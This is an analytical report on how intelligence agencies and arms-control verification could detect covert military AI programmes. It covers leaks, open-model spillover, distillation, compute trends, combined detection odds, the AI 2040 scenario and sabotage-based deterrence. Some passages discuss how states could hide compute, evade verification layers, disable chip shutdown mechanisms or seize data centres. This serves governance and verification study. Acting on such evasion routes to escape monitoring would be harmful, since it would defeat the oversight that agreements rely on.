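Scher judges whistleblowers and intelligence gathering likely to be the most effective ways to detect covert AI research. Both already exist. Neither depends on knowing where the chips are, which matters because early research can use very little compute. Scher cites an estimate that developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents for around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. Researchers need much more compute to check that an idea works at full scale, which makes them easier to detect.

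Secret military AI is harder to detect than the research Scher considers, because no agreement bans it. A whistleblower under Scher's agreement would be reporting a violation that the state had promised to prevent, whereas someone who reveals a classified military project today is usually committing a crime. There are also no penalties to fund a reward for whistleblowers.

Human sources may also become scarcer as AI does more of the research. Scher expects that once AI systems are capable enough, a covert project will need compute but few or no human experts. Analysts could not detect a programme without researchers by looking for gaps in publication, unusual career moves or disgruntled staff.

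### Open and closed political systems

Most of these mechanisms should work better in open countries, where employees can talk to journalists and courts can order disclosure. In a closed country, employees interviewed under government supervision may give only the official account, and a foreign sting operation could end in arrests. Officials may also assume that secret orders override a leader's public statement. Warrants would need the government's cooperation in either kind of country.

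A programme is also more likely to be revealed when more people understand its purpose. The table is based on the purely illustrative assumption that each of these people independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the programme in a given year in an open country, and a 1 in 10,000 chance in a closed one.

| People who know the purpose | Chance of a leak within a year, open country | Chance of a leak within a year, closed country |
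|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Almost certain | 63% |

On these assumptions, a closed state can tell ten times as many people as an open one can for the same risk. A small team is fairly safe in either system. Argentina's enrichment project is an example, as only about a dozen people knew all of it. But people don't decide independently whether to talk, and one unpopular decision could turn many of them into potential sources at once.

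Information does leak from closed systems. The Insider published documents, including a signed protocol from talks in Moscow in June 2023, on secret Russian–Chinese weapons work that included autonomous swarms of attack drones. Such leaks are probably more common than public cases suggest, since intelligence agencies rarely announce their successes.

Recruiting such a source is difficult. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, warns that AI can search camera footage and travel records for signs of a secret meeting. The China researcher William Matthews doubts that CIA recruitment videos will persuade Chinese officials, since contacting the agency would give their superiors grounds to imprison them. Mulligan sees one opportunity, because many people who work on AI are uneasy about its dangers and some may respond to an appeal about safety even if an appeal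 to help America win would fail.

An informant may also be lying. Mulligan expects AI to help fabricators invent plausible reports, photographs and documents. Technical detail used to offer some protection, because few people could make it up convincingly. Analysts who hear of a secret AI laboratory will need to check the story against purchases, power supplies or another source.

### The military complex in Beijing

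A construction site near Beijing shows how easily people can suspect more than the evidence supports. The complex covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and appears to include underground construction. Grey Dynamics' *China's Military Ambition Seen in World's Largest Command Center* reports that military experts expect it to replace the PLA's existing command centre in the Western Hills.

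In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests that the site could also hide a data centre for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council giving a personal opinion, points out that a command centre would justify heavy security. A nearby lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat, and the site has plenty of room to expand.

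Webster also admits that a preliminary, non-specialist review found "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" at the site. The features Webster describes show only that the site might be suitable. A command centre built to survive a war would also have guards, tunnels and a lot of land, so their presence does little to favour one explanation over the other.

The size comparison is weaker still. Webster contrasts the Beijing complex with a 92-acre Meta campus in Louisiana, but 92 acres is roughly the planned floor area of the buildings. The site covers about 2,250 acres and is larger than the Beijing complex.

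Webster adds that a government committed to a covert programme would try to conceal the evidence. That may be true, but analysts who relied on this assumption could never rule out any site, because they would treat finding nothing as consistent with successful concealment.

Chinese policy documents don't settle the matter either. *Does China Care About AGI?*, a February 2026 analysis by Kyle Chan of RAND, found that they rarely mentioned AGI, according to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation argued in October 2025 that AGI had become central to Beijing's strategy, but he relied heavily on a Chinese term that can also mean "general-purpose AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a sceptic like Chan, acknowledged that he had no view into China's defence sector, where a covert programme would most likely be.

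Power and cooling would be more informative. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW, probably far more than a command centre needs for its offices and communications. A substation able to supply that much power, or warm water in the lake, would therefore favour Webster's explanation.

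## How civilian AI advances change the size of a military programme

A military needs a 130 MW substation only if it trains a large model itself, and often it doesn't have to. Spillover, the movement of civilian models, methods, chips and skills into military use, lets a military skip many of the steps that outsiders can most easily see.

### What a military can take from civilians

| Source | Visible step it removes | Trace that may remain |
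|---|---|---|
| Downloadable model | The training run and the data centre for it | Papers or tenders that name the model |
| Purchased access to a model or cloud chips | Buying and housing chips | The provider's account records |
| A stronger model's outputs | Much of the data preparation and some of the training | Unusual queries to the stronger model |
| Published methods | Many of the experiments that come before a final training run | Very little |
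| Civilian staff and suppliers | Recruiting and training a specialist workforce | Contracts and job changes |
| Chips in civilian data centres | New chip orders and construction | Computing that declared work doesn't explain |

Downloading a civilian model reduces the size of a military programme the most. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run or modify the model without the company knowing. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most Chinese AI laboratories publish their weights, and that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, so they would fit on a portable drive. The sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory requested in May 2025 have enough combined memory to hold a model of that size.

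Purchased access to computing power leaves more evidence, but the supplier holds it. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that in July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. Such a contract would let the unit use restricted chips without ordering any.

Published research can reduce the computing a military needs to develop AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about a tenth of that on the final training runs of models it released. Much of the rest paid for experiments. A military that learned from published papers what had worked could skip many of these experiments and would have much less need for a large research cluster.

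Civilian suppliers have not replaced the traditional defence sector in China. Of the fifteen organisations that won the most AI-related contracts in CSET's sample of PLA award notices, eleven were state-owned firms or research institutions linked to defence. Foreign analysts can still learn a good deal by watching these familiar organisations.

### Training, adapting and running a model

A military needs very different amounts of compute to train a frontier model from scratch, adapt an open model, or run a model at large scale. The comparison below keeps the earlier training assumptions of 40% of an H100's full speed and 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

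The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is fifty times as much as the 2024 frontier run in the earlier examples. A run that size would take 100,000 H100s about five months.

For adaptation, the example is ChatBIT, a Chinese military chatbot based on a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights). Its developers used 100,000 records of military dialogue. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token of text. If a record contains 1,000 tokens, one pass through the data requires:

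6 × 13 billion parameters × 100 million tokens ≈ 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

A single server with eight H100s could do this in under an hour. The draft treaty limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training is strict compared with similar proposals, but it would allow about 13,000 jobs of this size.

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose an army keeps 100,000 AI agents working around the clock, each reading and writing 100 tokens a second. If the model uses 40 billion parameters per token and the chips run at 10% of their full speed, the army needs 8,000 H100s.

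| Task | Computation | H100s | Time | Power | Likely signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model on the scale of Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 5 months | 130 MW | Chip orders, construction, cooling, a large substation |
| Adapt a 13-billion-parameter model | 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 8 | Under an hour | 10 kW | Perhaps a paper, a tender or an informant |
| Run 100,000 agents | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year | 8,000 | Continuous | 10 MW | The same as a commercial AI service of that size |

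Monitoring large training runs will miss the adaptation. Even if inspectors accounted for 99.99% of a year's computing at a site with 100,000 H100s, the remaining 0.01% would be enough for more than 15,000 jobs like ChatBIT's. The army could also do the work on a server in an ordinary office.

Over a year, the 8,000 chips that run the agents could instead complete ten training runs at the 2024 frontier, so an analyst who knew only the size of the site might suspect that the army was secretly training models. Inspectors who confirmed that nobody was training anything might wrongly classify the site as harmless, since an army that uses AI to choose targets does so by running a model.

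The line between training and running has also become less clear. Daley points out in War on the Rocks that reasoning models can gain new abilities by working longer on a problem, without another training run. A developer can also use one model to produce training material for the next. A site of a given size can do more of this work each year. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An analyst using last year's ratio of agents to computing capacity would underestimate the number of agents a site could run by nearly half.

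Barnett concludes that governments should act before anyone trains a dangerous model. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and nobody has a reliable way to verify that a state has deleted every copy. Open models can already do many military tasks, however, and for those tasks the advice comes too late.

### How military use of Llama and DeepSeek became known

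ChatBIT's developers revealed it themselves. In June 2024, six researchers from three institutions, two of which are part of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, published a paper on how they had adapted Meta's Llama 2 model to build a tool that would process intelligence and help commanders make decisions. Reuters reported it in November (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had few ways to enforce them because anyone could download the model.

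The paper established what ChatBIT was for, but not how good it was or whether the PLA had put it into service. The researchers said it outperformed models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" and doubted they could have added much.

Pineau may be right to doubt ChatBIT, but a later project got good results from a small model. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-20b trained further on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. On four military tests, including combat medicine and cyber operations, the model matched or beat GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, in all but two settings. The developers wrote the tests themselves, and good answers to test questions don't prove that a system works in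 battle. But the model can run on a device with no network connection, where neither OpenAI nor a cloud provider could see how soldiers used it.

Chinese researchers have tried Llama for more specialised work too. Pomfret and Pang found a paper by two employees of the state aircraft maker AVIC, who used Llama 2 to help train airborne jamming strategies.

DeepSeek's models have since become more prominent in PLA documents. The Emerging Technology Observatory reports that in August 2025 one unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate text, analyse flight paths and compare images, and that another tender was for one to command a group of unmanned vehicles. The Jamestown Foundation found that PLA researchers value DeepSeek partly because it needs less computing power and can run on Huawei's chips.

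Their papers also describe problems. Experts at a PLA artillery academy considered DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous vehicles, and Jamestown reports that another model, V3, sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. These criticisms make the papers more useful to foreign analysts than the tenders, which describe only what a unit hopes to get.

In all these cases, researchers published papers or military buyers advertised for suppliers, so outsiders learned of the work without having to find a data centre. A unit that did the same work without publishing or advertising might leave nothing for foreign analysts to read.

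### Distillation

Distillation lets developers transfer some of a strong model's abilities to a smaller one by training the smaller model on the strong model's answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and needed only 3% of the computing used to train the original.

Chinese military researchers use the technique widely. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents, including more than 60 that Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed (AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026)). Researchers from PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyberwarfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a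 Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. OpenAI could in principle have noticed the requests, but it could not have seen what the Chinese model did afterwards.

Other projects distilled models to fit on military equipment. A team at the National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that drones could analyse video even after losing contact with their operators. The Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on field hardware during simulated operations at sea.

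On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* lists the six they named: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had been extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly got around geographic restrictions by using grey-market intermediaries known as "transfer stations".

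China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. It said that AI companies worldwide, including American ones, commonly use distillation, and accused the United States of "anxiety and double standards" (AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In private talks in July, Chinese officials had also defended the technique as standard. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment (NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*).

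Distillation is common and legal, as China says, but the American complaint is about companies that evade access restrictions and break the terms of service. Accounts also differ on how much distillation has contributed to the Chinese models. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason they had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering and data.

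The American agencies accused companies, not the PLA. Just Security argues that the extracted capabilities could still reach the Chinese military through military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between the civilian and military sectors. The PLA's tenders for DeepSeek and Qwen models make that plausible, although they don't show which of those models' capabilities, if any, came from American models.

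American companies are much more likely to notice a commercial campaign to collect their models' answers than a small military one. Anthropic says that three Chinese laboratories generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*). Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a Qwen model, NDTV reports. Even if they discarded nine answers for each one they kept, they would have made 50,000 requests, or 0.3% of the traffic Anthropic described.

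### Falling compute needs and the search for hidden sites

A state that insists on training its own model will also need less compute over time. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this will eventually defeat searches for hidden data centres, even if other parts of an AI agreement keep working. Inspectors can still monitor known chips when a violation takes less compute, and can still track new chips from a few factories. But they have to distinguish a hidden data centre from other buildings, which is harder when the data centre is smaller because many more buildings resemble it.

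How quickly compute needs are falling is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found the training compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. Epoch AI's newsletter puts the factor at about ten, with an 80% range from two to fifty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the least compute any model has used to reach each level of ability, and estimates that this minimum halves every two months.

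The estimates differ so much because developers rarely disclose their training compute and few tests remain useful for long, so a few unusual models can distort the result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of one method could suggest a yearly improvement of 5¹² times, which is more than 200 million times.

The table applies Epoch AI's range to a model that today takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

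| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10,000 H100s can train it in a month | Years until 100 H100s can train it in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| 10-fold | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 50-fold | 1.0 | 2.2 |

A site with 10,000 H100s is close to the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, and a site with the same computing power but newer chips would be harder to find. If power efficiency keeps improving 1.6-fold a year, the same computing power would need only about 6 MW after 1.7 years. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so on the middle estimate a state could train its equivalent below the satellite limit by early 2027.

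The same trend would force negotiators to keep lowering any treaty limit on training. Barnett expects limits based on compute to become unworkable if progress continues until one consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model, and so favours restricting some AI research as well as chips. That might slow the decline in compute needs, but states would then have to check what each other's researchers were doing, including researchers in classified programmes.

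### Whether a small secret project falls behind

Cheaper training helps large developers too. Frontier companies increase their training compute about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and also use better methods. A small secret project could reproduce last year's best model while its rivals built something much stronger.

Suppose a hidden site can use only 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model while the frontier is at 5 × 10²⁶, and everyone has the same methods. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year and methods become ten times as compute-efficient each year, the frontier advances annually by the equivalent of a fiftyfold increase in compute. The hidden site, with a fiftieth of the compute, therefore starts one year behind. If its compute does not grow, it will be about 1.8 years behind after two years.

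A covert programme could be further behind if the best methods work less well with little compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The study attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grew with scale. But its experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so its conclusion about frontier models relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

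Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that more compute also allows more experiments, which lead to better methods. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, since it competes with Chinese laboratories and wants tighter controls on their chips. But the paper also describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" on model intelligence, with American models at least several months ahead, which suggests that a developer with much less compute can stay fairly close. Anthropic attributes this largely to distillation and loopholes in export controls, but a secret military project might use both. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which weakens the case that a small project must fall far behind.

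How much a lag matters depends on the task. In cyberwarfare, a model that is a year old may fail against defences built with a newer one, but a model that recognises warships in satellite images doesn't get worse when a rival trains a better language model. The secret project can also stop training its own models and adapt the latest open one. Its lag then depends mainly on what civilian companies publish.

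### Estimating military potential from civilian models

When a military depends on civilian models, foreign analysts can also estimate its AI capabilities without finding its computers. They can download a model named in a PLA tender, train it further on public military texts and test it. *EdgeRunner 20B* shows that a small model and 1.6 million records can be enough for such an experiment. Its performance gives a rough minimum for what the PLA could achieve with the same model, because the PLA also has classified data and knows its own equipment better.

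Civilian companies' work also gives a rough upper limit on what a secret military programme could build. Analysts at the Emerging Technology Observatory believe that China's leading commercial laboratories, rather than its government, develop the country's most capable models. If none of those laboratories can build a model with a particular ability, a secret military team would need better methods or more compute than the laboratories have. Compute is scarce in China. Huawei's Horinger data centre, with nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents, would need about six months at full capacity to complete a training run as large as Grok 4's.

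Public models will become a less reliable guide if companies keep their best work private. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have begun to do this, and it released its own Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026. A government might get access to such a model long before foreign analysts could test it.

Analysts also have to judge how quickly a military could put a new model to use. Anthropic thinks a government could field a new capability, such as better targeting or control of drone swarms, within weeks. But PLA researchers found DeepSeek's response times erratic and its target assignments too aggressive, so they had more than a few weeks' work left.

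## How the sources of evidence combine into a chance of detection and a warning time

An intelligence agency can use several kinds of evidence at once. It might notice a gap in chip records, search satellite images for a building that could hold the missing chips, and then look for someone who works there. Suppose each source has its own chance, *p*, of revealing a covert programme within a year. If the sources succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one reveals the programme is:

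1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that one source misses the programme, so their product is the chance that they all do.

The percentages below are illustrative guesses based on the strengths and weaknesses of each source. Zero means a chance too small to matter. Nobody has published measured values, and Koopmanschap and Barten think it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies achieve by combining all their methods.

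| Source | Undeclared site with 100,000 H100s | Diversion in a state-controlled cloud | Small project using an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Satellite and heat images | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Purchases, tenders and publications | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Cloud provider's records | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Informants and intercepted messages | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| **At least one source** | **88%** | **32%** | **10%** |

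Combining the sources helps most with the large site, where the best single source has only a 60% chance of detecting it. The small project leaves little evidence to combine. If each source had a 5% chance of detecting it, it would take about 42 independent sources to reach 88%. Scher similarly thinks secret AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint and it needs relatively few chips.

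### Sources that fail together

The 88% is too high if the same precautions defeat several sources. A state that keeps its chip purchases out of the records will probably also disguise the building and vet its staff. Suppose half of the states that might build such a site are careful and half are careless, and each source's average chance of detecting the site is the same as before.

| Source | Careless state | Careful state | Average |
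|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Satellite and heat images | 95% | 25% | 60% |
| Purchases, tenders and publications | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Informants and intercepted messages | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| **At least one source** | **99.6%** | **45%** | **72%** |

The advantage over using satellites alone shrinks from 28 to 12 percentage points. An agency that knows its rival is careful should expect only a 45% chance of success.

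A single precaution can also weaken more than one source of evidence. Scher and Thiergart note that reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s. A site with its own reactor could stay out of both the utility's records and the order books for large grid connections.

Sources may also depend on one another. Without an informant's tip about where to look, for example, a satellite search may fail too.

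### Six layers of verification

An arms control agreement could add sources that intelligence agencies lack. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three monitor computing through the chips' own security features, network taps and sensors. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent" and expect that any one of them, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself.

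The layers collect evidence in different ways, but some share weaknesses. The network taps and the sensors would probably both need secure computers to analyse their data, so an attack on those computers could disable both layers. A small, loyal team could defeat whistleblower programmes and interviews, and would leave foreign spies few people to recruit. A hidden site would have no taps or sensors.

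If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation, six independent layers would catch 98% of violations. They would catch 88% if the layers failed in pairs, and 75% if all the technical layers failed together and so did all the human ones. That is still much better than one layer, but the case for near-certain detection assumes that the layers fail independently, which nobody has tested. Baker and colleagues also say it is unclear how effective any of the three human layers would be.

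### What false alarms cost

Even a modest chance of detection may deter a state if the penalty is large enough. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. With the illustrative figures, the penalty would have to be slightly more than the gain for the large site, about three times the gain for diversion and about ten times the gain for the small project.

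This rule assumes that only states that cheat face the penalty. Suppose an honest state has a 10% chance each year of facing the same penalty by mistake. Diverting chips would then raise its risk from 10% to 32%, and the penalty would have to be more than four times the gain to deter it. The small project would not raise the state's risk, so no penalty could deter the state from pursuing it.

Wider monitoring tends to produce more false alarms as well as more detections. If four independent sources each wrongly flag 5% of innocent sites, together they will flag 19%. If an agency waited for two sources to agree before acting, only 1.4% of innocent sites would cause a false alarm, but the chance of detecting the large site would fall from 88% to 53%. The agency would also lose time waiting for the second source.

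A missed programme may give a rival a capability nobody has prepared for. The harm from a mistaken accusation depends on the response. A request for clarification does little harm, but in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that investigators later found it no longer had. Smaller mistakes still waste analysts' time, especially when a building boom adds innocent sites, and accusations may make a state less willing to share data, which could feed the cycle of suspicion that Daley describes.

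### Delay before detection

A covert programme may finish before anyone discovers it. The next table uses the independent yearly chances and assumes that discovery is equally likely at any time of year. The typical delay is the time by which half of such programmes would be discovered if they kept running.

| Programme | Typical delay before detection | Time the project needs | Chance of detection before it finishes |
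|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared site with 100,000 H100s | 4 months | 2 years | 99% |
| Diversion in a state-controlled cloud | 22 months | 1 month | 3% |
| Small project using an open model | 7 years | 1 month | Under 1% |

The two years allow about 18 months for construction and five months for a training run on the scale of Grok 4. The diverted chips are equivalent to 10,000 H100s and are used to complete a training run on the scale of a 2024 frontier model. The small project uses 100 H100s to adapt an existing model.

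Diversion has about a one in three chance of being detected within a year, but only a one in thirty chance of being detected before the training run ends. For the large site, a four-month delay is probably too short, because analysts recognise a data centre partly by its cooling equipment, which arrives late in construction. If satellites reveal nothing in the first year, the chance of detection that year falls from 88% to 71%. There would still be many chances to find the site before its work was finished.

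Known delays before a project becomes public vary widely. Google's role in Project Maven became public after about six months, and Unit 8200's use of Microsoft's cloud after three and a half years. *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia* (Ilie, 2026) relays a New York Times report that China's spy agency is running a secret campaign to help Chinese companies obtain advanced AI chips. The campaign had been under way for several years when details became public in November 2026. Foreign intelligence agencies may have known about any of these projects earlier.

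Late detection can still be useful. An army may use an adapted model for years, so a rival that learns of it in the second year can prepare defences or change its own plans, though it is too late to stop the army from getting the model.

### Hidden computing in AI 2040

In *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project tries to estimate how much computing a state could hide and how quickly the state could use it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and postpone superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) until 2040. They jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can audit.

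The group's 80% range for the share of the world's AI compute that China could secretly acquire is 0.1% to 1.4%. This assumes that China starts a competent diversion effort a year before the deal and that American enforcement is also competent. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of topics for further research, a reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2 has today. According to a reply, this figure does not yet account for detection.

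Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the forecasters expect investigators to trace 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the other 1.5% would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly develop better AI. The long warning time therefore comes mainly from how slowly the project would progress even if nobody found it.

That conclusion depends heavily on a guess about research speed. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio applied to a second tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of the compute would be 36 times slower, with a range of 12 to 64. An explosion that took a year with full compute would then take 36 years, but one that took three months could take as little as three years. The forecasters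 say most of their uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

The analysis also rests on the judgement that the two countries can eventually agree on whether they can prevent the theft of model weights. A secret project that stole a finished model could skip years of work.

Recent experience suggests that the range for hidden compute may be optimistic. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, 290,000 H100-equivalents, was about 1.4% of the world's compute. This estimate isn't directly comparable to the range, because many smuggled chips are used for ordinary commercial work and investigators might trace some of them after a deal. Enforcement in the scenario is also stricter than it has been in practice. But the comparison shows how much the range depends on assuming competent American enforcement.

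Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, is more confident. He argues that about 99% of relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). The forecasters put the chance of such a deal at only 5–20%.

One commenter on *AI 2040* guesses that espionage would have a better than 70% chance of uncovering a covert project in a world where governments have also dismantled the chip supply chain. The commenter adds that hidden chips would mostly fail after about five years and be hard to replace.

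Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, considers a state that openly breaks the deal and seizes its declared data centres. Under the plan, the other side could destroy them. Davidson warns that a delay of days could be fatal, because by then the state might have disabled any shutdown mechanism in the chips and sent troops to defend the buildings. It might also have copied the model weights elsewhere just before the attack. A deal could therefore give a decade's warning of a small secret project but almost no warning of a takeover of the large sites that inspectors visit.

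The decade is the wrong measure of warning time for ordinary military AI, because an army that wants a model to find warships or plan air strikes doesn't need an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project leaves open whether the deal should limit AI weapons, partly because a state might develop them in secret.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence that does not rely on an inspection agreement, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* gives cyberattacks as an example of such sabotage and suggests that the threat alone might deter a state from trying.

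MAIM depends much more on early detection than mutual assured destruction, the doctrine its name echoes. A country can deter a nuclear attack without advance warning because it can retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, saboteurs have to find the right data centre, work out what it is doing and act before the model is finished. On the illustrative figures, they would have a 3% chance of learning about a month-long diverted run in time.

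Deterrence also requires several steps to succeed in sequence. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* gives the example of an American project that threatens China. China must detect the project in time and be willing to sabotage it, and the United States must then back down rather than risk a world war. If each of these three steps had a 70% chance given the steps before, the whole sequence would have only a 34% chance. Adding sources of evidence improves only the chance of timely detection.

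In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford identifies another premise, that the first country with superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage even over nuclear-armed rivals. A state that doubted this would have less reason to risk a war by attacking. According to a summary in Longterm Wiki, other critics object that rivals may be unable to observe a dangerous project, that nobody has defined which projects would justify sabotage, and that an attack could escalate.

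In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that the threat of sabotage already exists and that the task is to make it more stable. The Center for AI Safety recommends agreeing on escalation procedures, being more transparent about AI infrastructure, and building data centres far from cities.

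Transparency would help with large sites that states are willing to reveal but would do less to expose hidden ones. A state that expects sabotage also has a reason to hide its most sensitive work. MAIM is therefore more credible against huge projects that rivals can already see than against diversion and small military projects.

False alarms are especially dangerous when the response is an attack. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes a September 2026 report that calls for the United States to begin preparing drills in response to China's AI development. Webster, for example, suspects that an AGI project is hidden in a military complex in Beijing. If the suspicion were wrong, a strike meant to stop an AI project would hit a military command centre in the Chinese capital.

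### Three inspections or seven

Better evidence can reduce the chance of missing a covert programme, but governments still must decide how small that chance needs to be. In the test-ban talks, the American and Soviet answers changed several times. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States suggested 20, according to a chronology in Time. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted inspections only to send in "NATO spies".

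The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that Khrushchev again accepted the principle of inspections in a letter to Kennedy on 19 December 1962. By February 1963 the United States had reduced its demand to seven inspections, while the Soviet Union would allow two or three. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records disagreement within the Kennedy administration over how many were necessary. In March, The Harvard Crimson argued that by asking for only seven, the United States had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed very few.

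Science alone could not settle the number of inspections. Suppose that 100 tremors a year might have been nuclear tests and that inspectors chose among them at random. If ten were secret tests, three inspections would have a 27% chance of reaching at least one of them, seven would have a 53% chance and 20 would have a 90% chance. If there were only one secret test, the chances would be 3%, 7% and 20%. A government worried about a long series of tests might accept seven inspections, while one that feared a single test might reject even 20. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but governments would still have to decide which risk to guard against.

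*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation (2025)* cites an IAEA safeguards target of about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. The paper estimates the remaining risk by multiplying the rate at which states attempt secret programmes by the chance that each goes undetected, then summing over time. With one attempt every two years, a 90% chance of detection would mean an average of one missed programme every 20 years, while a 32% chance would mean nearly seven over the same period.

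Governments have set no such standard for military AI. Daley writes in War on the Rocks that negotiators would have to decide how large an undeclared training run they must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly.

The 1963 test ban treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Negotiators reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which removed the need for the inspections that worried the Soviet Union, and finished after 12 days of talks in Moscow, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. A similar agreement on AI might limit only training runs large enough for each side to detect on its own, and leave armies free to adapt open models.
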